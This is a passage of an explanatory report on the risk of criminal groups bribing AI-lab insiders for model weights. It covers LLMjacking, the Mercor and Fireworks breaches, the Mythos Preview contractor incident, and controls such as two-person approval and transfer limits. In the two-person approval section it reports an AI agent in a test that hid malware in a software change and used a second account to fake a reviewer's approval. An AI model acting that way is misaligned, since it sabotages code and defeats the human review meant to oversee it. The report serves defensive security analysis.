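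### Running the model or renting it out

Criminals already use AI in their work. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, October 2026) reports that the security firm SOCRadar found AI chats on exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups.

A private copy of a frontier model would have some advantages for an extortion group. The developer could not see the group's prompts, refuse to answer them or close its accounts. Sellers already advertise these benefits. Trellix, a security company, describes a hacking tool called APEX AI that buyers install on their own machines, so no AI provider can record what they do with it or ban them. It would also keep working if the seller disappeared. Trellix could not confirm that the tool works as well as the advertisement claims.

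The hardware is expensive, but a group that had collected a few large ransoms could certainly run a stolen model for its own members. RAND puts the weights of a model like GPT-4 in the terabytes. Loading one terabyte takes 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the capacity of Nvidia's H100, and a group could rent them or use someone else's cloud account. RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Serving thousands of customers would take many more chips, and a cloud company might notice the activity.

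The stolen model would also have to compete with cheaper options. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which criminals can download for free and run privately. Criminals can also use the newest commercial models through stolen accounts, a practice known as LLMjacking. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) cites Google researchers who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access. Some groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others, who resell it.

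Resellers of stolen access can undercut almost anyone because the victim pays for the computing. They can also switch to a new model on the day it comes out. A group with stolen weights would have to pay for chips, unless it stole those too, and its model would go out of date. It could charge more only for answers that the developer's safeguards would otherwise block.

ReliaQuest found that the underground market concentrates on access to existing AI because building a good hacking tool is expensive and unreliable. A group that stole a lab's weights would avoid the cost of training a model, but would still have to connect it to other software and keep it running. A gang that mainly wants help writing emails or code could get it for far less than it would cost to bribe a lab employee.

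### Publishing the weights

Publication is the easiest option because it requires no buyer or chips, only enough bandwidth to share the files until other people have copies. Model weights have been leaked before, though no extortion group is known to have been involved. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. It cites reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

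Some extortionists enjoy an audience, as Lapsus$ did. In August 2026, a series of leaks from the unreleased game Grand Theft Auto VI came with a manifesto and a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that people mostly buy as a joke or a gamble. Researchers quoted in *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet* (Kapko, 2026) said this was a familiar form of extortion with an unusually large audience.

Stolen game footage is suited to being released a little at a time, because each clip attracts attention and leaves more to release the next day. Model weights aren't, because part of the file is just a list of numbers that most people can't use. The group would get publicity by releasing the whole file, and would then have nothing left to threaten the developer with.

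A group that wanted to publish the weights for fame would have no ransom to share with an insider. It would have to pay any bribe out of earlier income, or find an employee who wanted to leak the weights anyway. An extortion group therefore gains much more from threatening to publish than from publishing, except when publishing makes its next victim take it seriously.

### What criminals have taken from AI companies

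#### Mercor

Mercor, a San Francisco startup valued at $10 billion, hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. Its customers include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2026, Mercor lost data after criminals tampered with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services.

According to The Next Web, the attackers, a group called TeamPCP, first compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to obtain a LiteLLM maintainer's login. They then used the login to publish two malicious versions of the library, which searched any computer that ran them for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent what they found to the attackers. These versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan,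 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

Someone using the name Lapsus$ then claimed to have Mercor's data, posted samples and began auctioning it. The samples included what looked like Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says the evidence points towards TeamPCP despite the Lapsus$ name. Both groups could have been involved, since researchers at the security firm Wiz think TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups.

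The hackers claimed to have four terabytes of data. According to them and to court filings, this included 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database. Most of the rest, about three terabytes, was video interview recordings and identity documents, so most of the data concerned Mercor's contractors and had little to do with how anyone's AI worked.

Mercor's customers were more worried about the rest of the data, which may have shown how they choose training data, tell people to label it, and train their models. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. The breach may also have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Mercor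 soon faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*. Mercor strongly disputed claims about how it had handled contractors' data.

The auction shows that extortionists think they can make money from data tied to AI developers, but they may not have set out to steal it, because the poisoned library would have compromised any company that installed it. None of these accounts mentions a bribed employee or stolen model weights, and The Next Web doesn't report that anyone bought the data.

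The breach also suggests that training methods may be more worth stealing than weights. They take up less space, need no special hardware, and may still be useful after the developer replaces the model. In this case, a single supplier held information about several rival developers, so a group could get such secrets without approaching anyone at a lab.

#### Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the first, attackers used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. In the second, they broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks blamed the first on a financially motivated criminal group and said it affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies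 Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The secrets were mostly digital keys that let programs connect to other services.

In *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese report on the company's notice, 杨 (2026) says the incomplete models were unfinished weights. This is probably the closest any extortion or theft group is publicly known to have come to what worries AI labs. But the weights belonged to Fireworks' customers and were presumably customised models, not frontier ones.

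According to 杨, the attackers wanted access tokens to resell, as in other LLMjacking cases. Greig and Claims Journal don't mention a ransom demand or any attempt to sell the models. If these reports are complete, the criminals could get to model weights but were more interested in tokens for other people's accounts. That makes sense, because a token is easy to sell and a buyer can check in seconds that it works.

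### What TrendAI's forecast rests on

TrendAI calls the AI sector "the next high-value target" for criminals who recruit insiders. It expects demand for these insiders to grow because AI companies are accumulating model weights, training data and privileged access to systems, which employees could steal or misuse.

The forecast comes at the end of a study of real advertisements, but TrendAI's summary describes none aimed at AI lab staff. It covers nine areas, including telecoms, finance, healthcare, shipping and retail, but not AI companies. ITPro's account of the full study gives prices and examples from several industries, none of them from an AI developer. The forecast appears to combine an observed trend in recruitment with the reasonable assumption that criminals target valuable data.

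Criminals may well start recruiting at AI companies even if they have little interest in model weights. ITPro reports prices of $1,000 to $7,000 for lifting a ban on a social media account, and AI companies also ban accounts. Stolen AI access is already traded, so an employee who could restore banned accounts or issue usage credits could sell these services repeatedly, at far less risk than stealing a frontier model. There is no evidence yet that anyone is recruiting for this, but it would resemble the existing market much more closely than stealing weights would.

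### Has a group approached an AI lab's employees?

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published reports of an extortion group offering an employee of a frontier AI developer money for model weights, or advertising for insiders at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Several reports describe cases similar enough to be mistaken for one of these.

Lapsus$ named Microsoft, which now develops its own AI models, in its 2022 advertisement. The group wanted remote access to the company's network and did not ask for anything related to AI.

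Intel 471 has seen criminals recruiting insiders at major cloud providers. This is probably the most relevant evidence, because AI companies keep models and data on other companies' machines, as Fireworks did, and a bribed employee there might help an attacker reach an AI customer's systems. However, Help Net Security, reporting on the research, says demand for cloud logins centres on services such as Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Slack, which almost every kind of business uses.

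Sophos reproduces an underground advertisement for an "OpenAI prompt engineer" as an example of criminals hiring specialists. The poster was looking for skill at writing instructions for OpenAI's models, not for access to the company.

In 2024, attackers pretending to need help with an AI tool sent malicious files to AI experts at a US company. They tried to trick the experts rather than bribe them, although Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) treated the campaign as a sign of growing insider threats. Proofpoint, the security firm that found the campaign, did not name the company.

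OpenAI also had secrets stolen in early 2023, when a hacker got into an online forum where its staff discussed the company's technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The hacker appeared to be an individual with no government ties, and the article mentions neither a bribe nor a ransom demand.

OpenAI told its staff and board about that breach in April 2023 but not the public, who learned of it from the press the following year. An AI developer could keep an attempted bribe secret in the same way, and would have even less reason to announce one that failed. A few private offers could therefore have gone unreported. A broad campaign like the one Lapsus$ ran against phone companies would be much harder to miss, because security firms watch the channels where these groups advertise for insiders and have reported many ads aimed at less famous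 employers.

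## What stops a bribed employee, at an AI lab or elsewhere?

Employees of Tesla and the BBC received offers and reported them before the criminals got anything. When an employee accepted an offer, the employer usually found out much later.

| Case | What exposed it | What the criminals had by then |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Employee's report | Nothing |
| DemonWare emails | Email filter | Nothing |
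| BBC | Employee's report | Nothing |
| CrowdStrike | Internal investigation | Screenshots, possibly login cookies |
| Coinbase | Checks on agents' lookups, then the extortion email | Customer records |
| C&M Software | Phone call from another bank | About two hours of transfers |
| DigitalMint | Federal investigation | $75.3 million in ransoms |

Reporting of bribe offers therefore has the best record, although the people who reported them may never have intended to accept. Monitoring by employers has a weaker record. It caught the CrowdStrike insider and some of Coinbase's support agents, but Coinbase seems to have learned how much had been taken only when the criminals demanded money.

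These cases provide little evidence about technical defences, because a defence that works may leave nothing to report. Suppose an employee sells a password and the buyer can't use it, because the login also needs a device the buyer doesn't have. The gang gives up, the employee keeps quiet and the company never hears about it. The argument for most technical measures therefore depends on how the known attacks worked and whether the measure would have hindered them.

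### Getting people to report offers

A company can encourage reports by giving staff someone to call at any hour, promising that an honest report won't count against them, and perhaps paying a reward. At Tesla, the report went from the employee's manager to an investigator within hours. On a Sunday, Tidy decided to tell the BBC's security team but put it off until the next morning, and the gang began bombarding his phone with login requests.

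Reports hurt a gang even when they come from people who would have refused anyway. In the earlier invented example of a $10 million ransom, each approach was worth $6,200 to the gang on average and each report cost it $16,000, so approaching employees stops being worthwhile once about 39% of them report it. The $16,000 figure is based on the assumption that a report makes the gang's other methods 10% less valuable. If the company reacts strongly enough to make them 40% less valuable, for example by warning its help desk to expect calls, the approaches stop being worthwhile at a reporting rate of about 10%.

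The reward for reporting an offer doesn't have to match the bribe, because it is meant to get a report from someone who would otherwise just delete the message. A very large reward would tempt people to invent offers. Even a small one would produce some false alarms, which somebody has to check.

Employees who have already accepted a bribe are harder to persuade to report it. The Brazilian worker sold his password months before the theft, so a confession during that time could have prevented it. An employer could promise leniency to people who come forward early, but that would make accepting a bribe slightly less risky, and the employer can't promise that the police will be lenient too.

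### Access that an employee can't hand over

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its model weights. Several of them would have hindered the bribery schemes at other companies.

Anthropic staff log in with hardware security keys, small devices that work only with the genuine website. Only computers that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems that hold weights. Anthropic also blocks sensitive operations from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials. A gang that bought a password from an employee would also need the key, the laptop and a way onto the right network. The network rule is also meant to make stolen login tokens useless on an attacker's own machines, so it should help against the theft of cookies like those the CrowdStrike insider allegedly handed over.

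Anthropic also allows only pre-approved software to run on its computers. A rule like this would probably have stopped the Tesla group's malware and the DemonWare program. It is less reliable against remote-control tools, because a company may have approved one for its help desk, and Medusa's attackers prefer to use a program the victim already has.

None of this stops an employee from doing the work personally, as the Brazilian worker did when he typed in the gang's commands. But a gang that needs the employee to do the work has to trust them with more of the plan. The employee also loses the best excuse, that somebody stole their password.

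These restrictions also inconvenience honest employees, who must wait for permission to install a program and can't work from an ordinary laptop. This is probably a bigger nuisance for AI researchers, who often try out new software, than for support agents who use the same few tools every day.

### Approval by a second person

At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve requests for access to model weights. If one employee in 100 would accept a bribe, the chance that two chosen at random would both accept is one in 10,000. A gang that has to approach two people is also more likely to be reported.

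The protection is weaker in practice because an honest second person may still approve the request. They may do so because a colleague they trust gave a plausible reason, or because they approve 20 such requests a day. Anthropic withheld part of its description of this control for safety reasons, so outsiders can't tell how the control addresses this problem.

The two approvals also have to come from two people. The worker at C&M created new accounts for the gang, and someone who can create accounts might be able to use one to approve their own requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes an AI agent doing something similar in a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent hid malware in a proposed change to a piece of free software, then used a second account it controlled to make it look as though someone had approved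 the change.

Requiring a second person's approval slows work down, especially at night or in an emergency. It makes sense for rare and dangerous actions, such as copying a model, but a support agent who needed approval for every customer would get very little done.

### Narrow and temporary privileges

A company could let support agents see a customer's record only while that customer has an open request. This would have limited how fast the Coinbase agents could collect records to sell, though they could still have copied the records of customers they were helping. The system would sometimes lock agents out of records they had good reason to open, and customers would wait longer.

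Some temporary privileges do less against a bribed employee than they appear to. Anthropic makes people with special rights in its cloud systems log in again every hour. Someone who steals a login session has at most an hour to use it, but a bribed employee can log in again. Rights that expire when the job is done help more, because the employee has to give a reason for getting them back.

### Slowing the data down

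Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. It doesn't publish the limit, but one terabyte would take just over nine days to copy at 10 megabits per second, or about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. A frontier model may take up several terabytes, and a transfer that lasts for days gives the security team time to notice and stop it. Microsoft interrupted a Lapsus$ download after the group boasted about it before it had finished.

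The same limit would hardly have helped Coinbase. If each of the 69,461 customer records took up 10 kilobytes, an employee could send out the whole set in about nine minutes at 10 megabits per second. A training method might fit on one page, and an employee can photograph a screen without sending anything over the network.

Developers also need to move weights between data centres to run their models, and some of those data centres belong to other companies. A thief could try to hide a theft among these transfers. Anthropic blocks its systems from writing weights to storage outside its control, but this protection depends on every data centre enforcing the rule. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies.

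### Watching the forums and watching the staff

A company can pay a firm to look for its name in recruitment posts. This may show which jobs criminals are interested in, and an investigator could pose as a buyer to find out who is selling. But none of the cases in the table was discovered through an advertisement, and private offers like the one to Tidy don't appear on forums.

Monitoring employees' behaviour works best when the job has a clear normal pattern. For example, a support agent who opens records without a customer request stands out. Monitoring is much less useful against someone like Martino, whose job required him to talk to criminals.

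False alarms are a serious problem because bribed employees are rare. Suppose one employee in a company of 10,000 has taken a bribe, and the company's software flags 90% of guilty employees and 1% of innocent ones. The software would flag about 100 innocent people and probably the guilty one. Investigators would have to look into all of them, perhaps reading their messages and asking about their debts.

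Monitoring employees can damage trust. People who feel that the company already suspects them may be less willing to report a strange message, and such reports are the defence with the best record. Heavy monitoring may also give some employees a grievance, which is one of the motives CISA lists for insider attacks. A company can reduce the damage by telling staff what it records and by monitoring sensitive systems more closely than people, but it is hard to say how much trust it would still lose.

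Some security officers recommend checks on employees' social contacts and finances, and even lie-detector tests, according to 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese business news article about insider-threat jobs at AI labs. The article also says that security teams can't overrule executives and that about 90% of companies ignore the risk of a compromised executive. If so, the strictest checks may fall on employees with less access than the executives.

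### Who can reach the weights?

A gang that wants model weights needs an employee who can copy them, and most employees of an AI developer probably can't. RAND pointed out in a 2024 study that people use weights constantly but rarely need to read the whole file. A researcher can query a model, or run an experiment on it, through a program that doesn't allow copying. The engineers who maintain the machines that store or load weights are harder to restrict this way.

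In 2024 RAND urged developers to keep all copies of their model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, and set up insider-threat programmes. It thought developers could do most of this within about a year, but found that none of its urgent recommendations was yet in place throughout the leading companies. It also recommended confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data while a program is using it. This could stop even an administrator from reading the weights, but RAND thought it would be harder to introduce.

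Many more people know a model's architecture, and more still know at least one useful training technique. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, looked at how to protect such techniques. The techniques are valuable because they save computing power. The amount needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The techniques exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, so a company can't lock them in one place.

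Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main proposed defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up the work so that few people know everything about a technique. One bribed researcher could then sell only part of it. The drawback is that researchers can't easily build on work they aren't allowed to see.

Staff without access to a model's weights still have access to things that a gang might find easier to sell. Support staff may see customers' details, and people who rate a model's answers may be able to use unreleased models.

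### Security levels for criminals and for states

RAND's 2024 study set out five security levels for model weights, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made a matching set for algorithmic secrets. Their first two levels are ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds protection against insiders and organised cybercrime, with measures such as an insider-threat programme and separate network zones. They think a normal company could probably still manage Level 3.

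Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works. They may involve isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Some of these measures may be impossible without a government's help.

Level 3 matters most for an extortion group. But bribery doesn't fit well into a ranking of attackers by skill, because a gang that could never hack its way to a lab's secrets can still message an employee. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. The evidence behind the 2024 levels is also thinner on this point than on hacking, since RAND interviewed 32 people, only two of them as insider-threat specialists.

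Anthropic says its protection for the weights of its more capable models should hold against "unsophisticated insiders" and most attackers who don't work for a state, including cybercriminals. It doesn't claim to stop sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

That definition depends on a person's access, not their skill. Anthropic therefore plans to stop an extortion group that tries to hack its way in, but not one that works through a bribed engineer with access to those systems. The ten controls would still hinder the engineer, particularly the second approval and the data-transfer restrictions, but Anthropic doesn't say they would be enough. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept the same limits in its August report and withheld caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying which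 six. The blog also cites Anthropic as saying that no leading AI developer can yet stop such insiders or the most capable state hackers.

Press reports suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic may fall slightly short of even level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below that level. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully" at level 3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

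Mehta nevertheless writes that the companies' defences may work against criminals. This may be true of hacking, since most gangs choose easier targets. The claim is less reassuring about bribery, because protection against insiders is supposed to begin at level 3, and it isn't clear which parts of level 3 the companies lack.

### Defences built against spies

AI developers have recently spent a lot on protection from insiders, mostly because they worry about foreign governments. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times account of what three of them do. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets its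 staff strictly, controls their access and monitors insider risk.

In a filing before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic also told investors that people with false identities had been applying for jobs there and that it expected this to continue. It warned that competitors and state-backed groups might pressure staff after they joined.

The labs are also looking for investigators. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for such work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. 虎嗅网 gives the same numbers, from the data firm Revelio Labs, but appears to be counting job openings. That seems more likely, because the article also quotes a former Secret Service agent who says the labs can't find enough people. OpenAI's count rose from nine to 22 in a year.

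OpenAI has advertised for an investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, offering a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. The investigator would piece together evidence from logs, access records and interviews, and would also check suppliers. In early 2024, OpenAI had asked for only three years' experience for a similar job.

Some of these measures work as well against criminals. A second approval or a limit on data transfers restricts an employee no matter who is paying them, and an investigator can notice unusual copying without knowing who wants the files. Anthropic says in its advertisement for a threat-intelligence engineer that advanced criminal groups, as well as states, are interested in the company.

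Other security measures are poorly suited to stopping bribed employees. Closed buildings and tented rooms help keep people from seeing or overhearing research secrets, but they would have made no difference at Coinbase or C&M, where the insiders misused access that their jobs gave them. Vetting applicants doesn't help against employees who were honest when they joined.

In October 2026 someone found a recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, behind a television in a meeting room used by OpenAI's executives. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) saw the case as a reason to restrict employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. That would limit how much one bribed employee could copy, but it would not stop a hidden microphone from recording people who still have access.

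Criminals are easier to defend against than states in one respect. Extortion groups have mostly offered money, whereas a government can appeal to an employee's patriotism or threaten their relatives. AI developers already pay their researchers well, so a gang would have to offer a lot to bribe one. Some people who work for developers through another company are not paid as well, and a smaller bribe could be enough.

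### Suppliers and the Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026 outsiders got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its skill at hacking. Bloomberg reported the breach on 21 April. According to The Next Web's summary of that report, the outsiders belonged to a private Discord group that looks for unreleased AI models. They started using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, apparently after guessing its web address from the pattern of the company's other addresses. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

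A web address alone would not normally be enough to use a restricted model. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg also reported that one member of the group was an Anthropic contractor, which helped the group get in. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a claim of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". Jungco reports in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that nobody had publicly identified the vendor and that Anthropic had no evidence that the incident extended beyond the vendor's system.

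Anthropic's August risk report, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), gave more detail about an April incident. A few contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. With it they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

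These are probably two accounts of the same incident, though neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is connects them. The month, the model and the involvement of contractors all match, and about two weeks passed between the model's announcement and Bloomberg's story. The guessed address and the API key are different explanations, but the group could have needed both. Even if there were two incidents, a supplier's access seems to have played a part in each.

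The group seems to have been mainly curious, and no bribe or ransom demand appears in these accounts. But an extortion group could have paid a contractor for the same access. That access would have been worth much less to the criminals than a copy of the weights, because once the developer switches off an API key, they have nothing to sell or to threaten the developer with.

The number of contractors is a larger concern. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback between May 2025 and April 2026. The companies that supplied these workers, not Anthropic, vetted them, and screened many of them only weakly. Anthropic thinks someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of these companies before April 2026.

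A developer can require suppliers to use the same logins, vetting and monitoring as it does, and can let suppliers' staff report bribe offers directly to the developer. With a similar arrangement, a TaskUs agent who received an offer could have told Coinbase, bypassing a supervisor who might also be involved. These requirements make the supplier more expensive, and the developer has to check that the supplier complies. Vetting 50,000 people, many of whom may stay only a few weeks, would also take a lot of work.

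Giving contractors less access is probably cheaper, for example through a key that works only for the model they are testing and expires when the task ends. Applying the same rules to all workers may be too lenient for the lowest-paid, since a bribe worth six months' pay to an outsourced support agent is only a few days' pay for some AI researchers.
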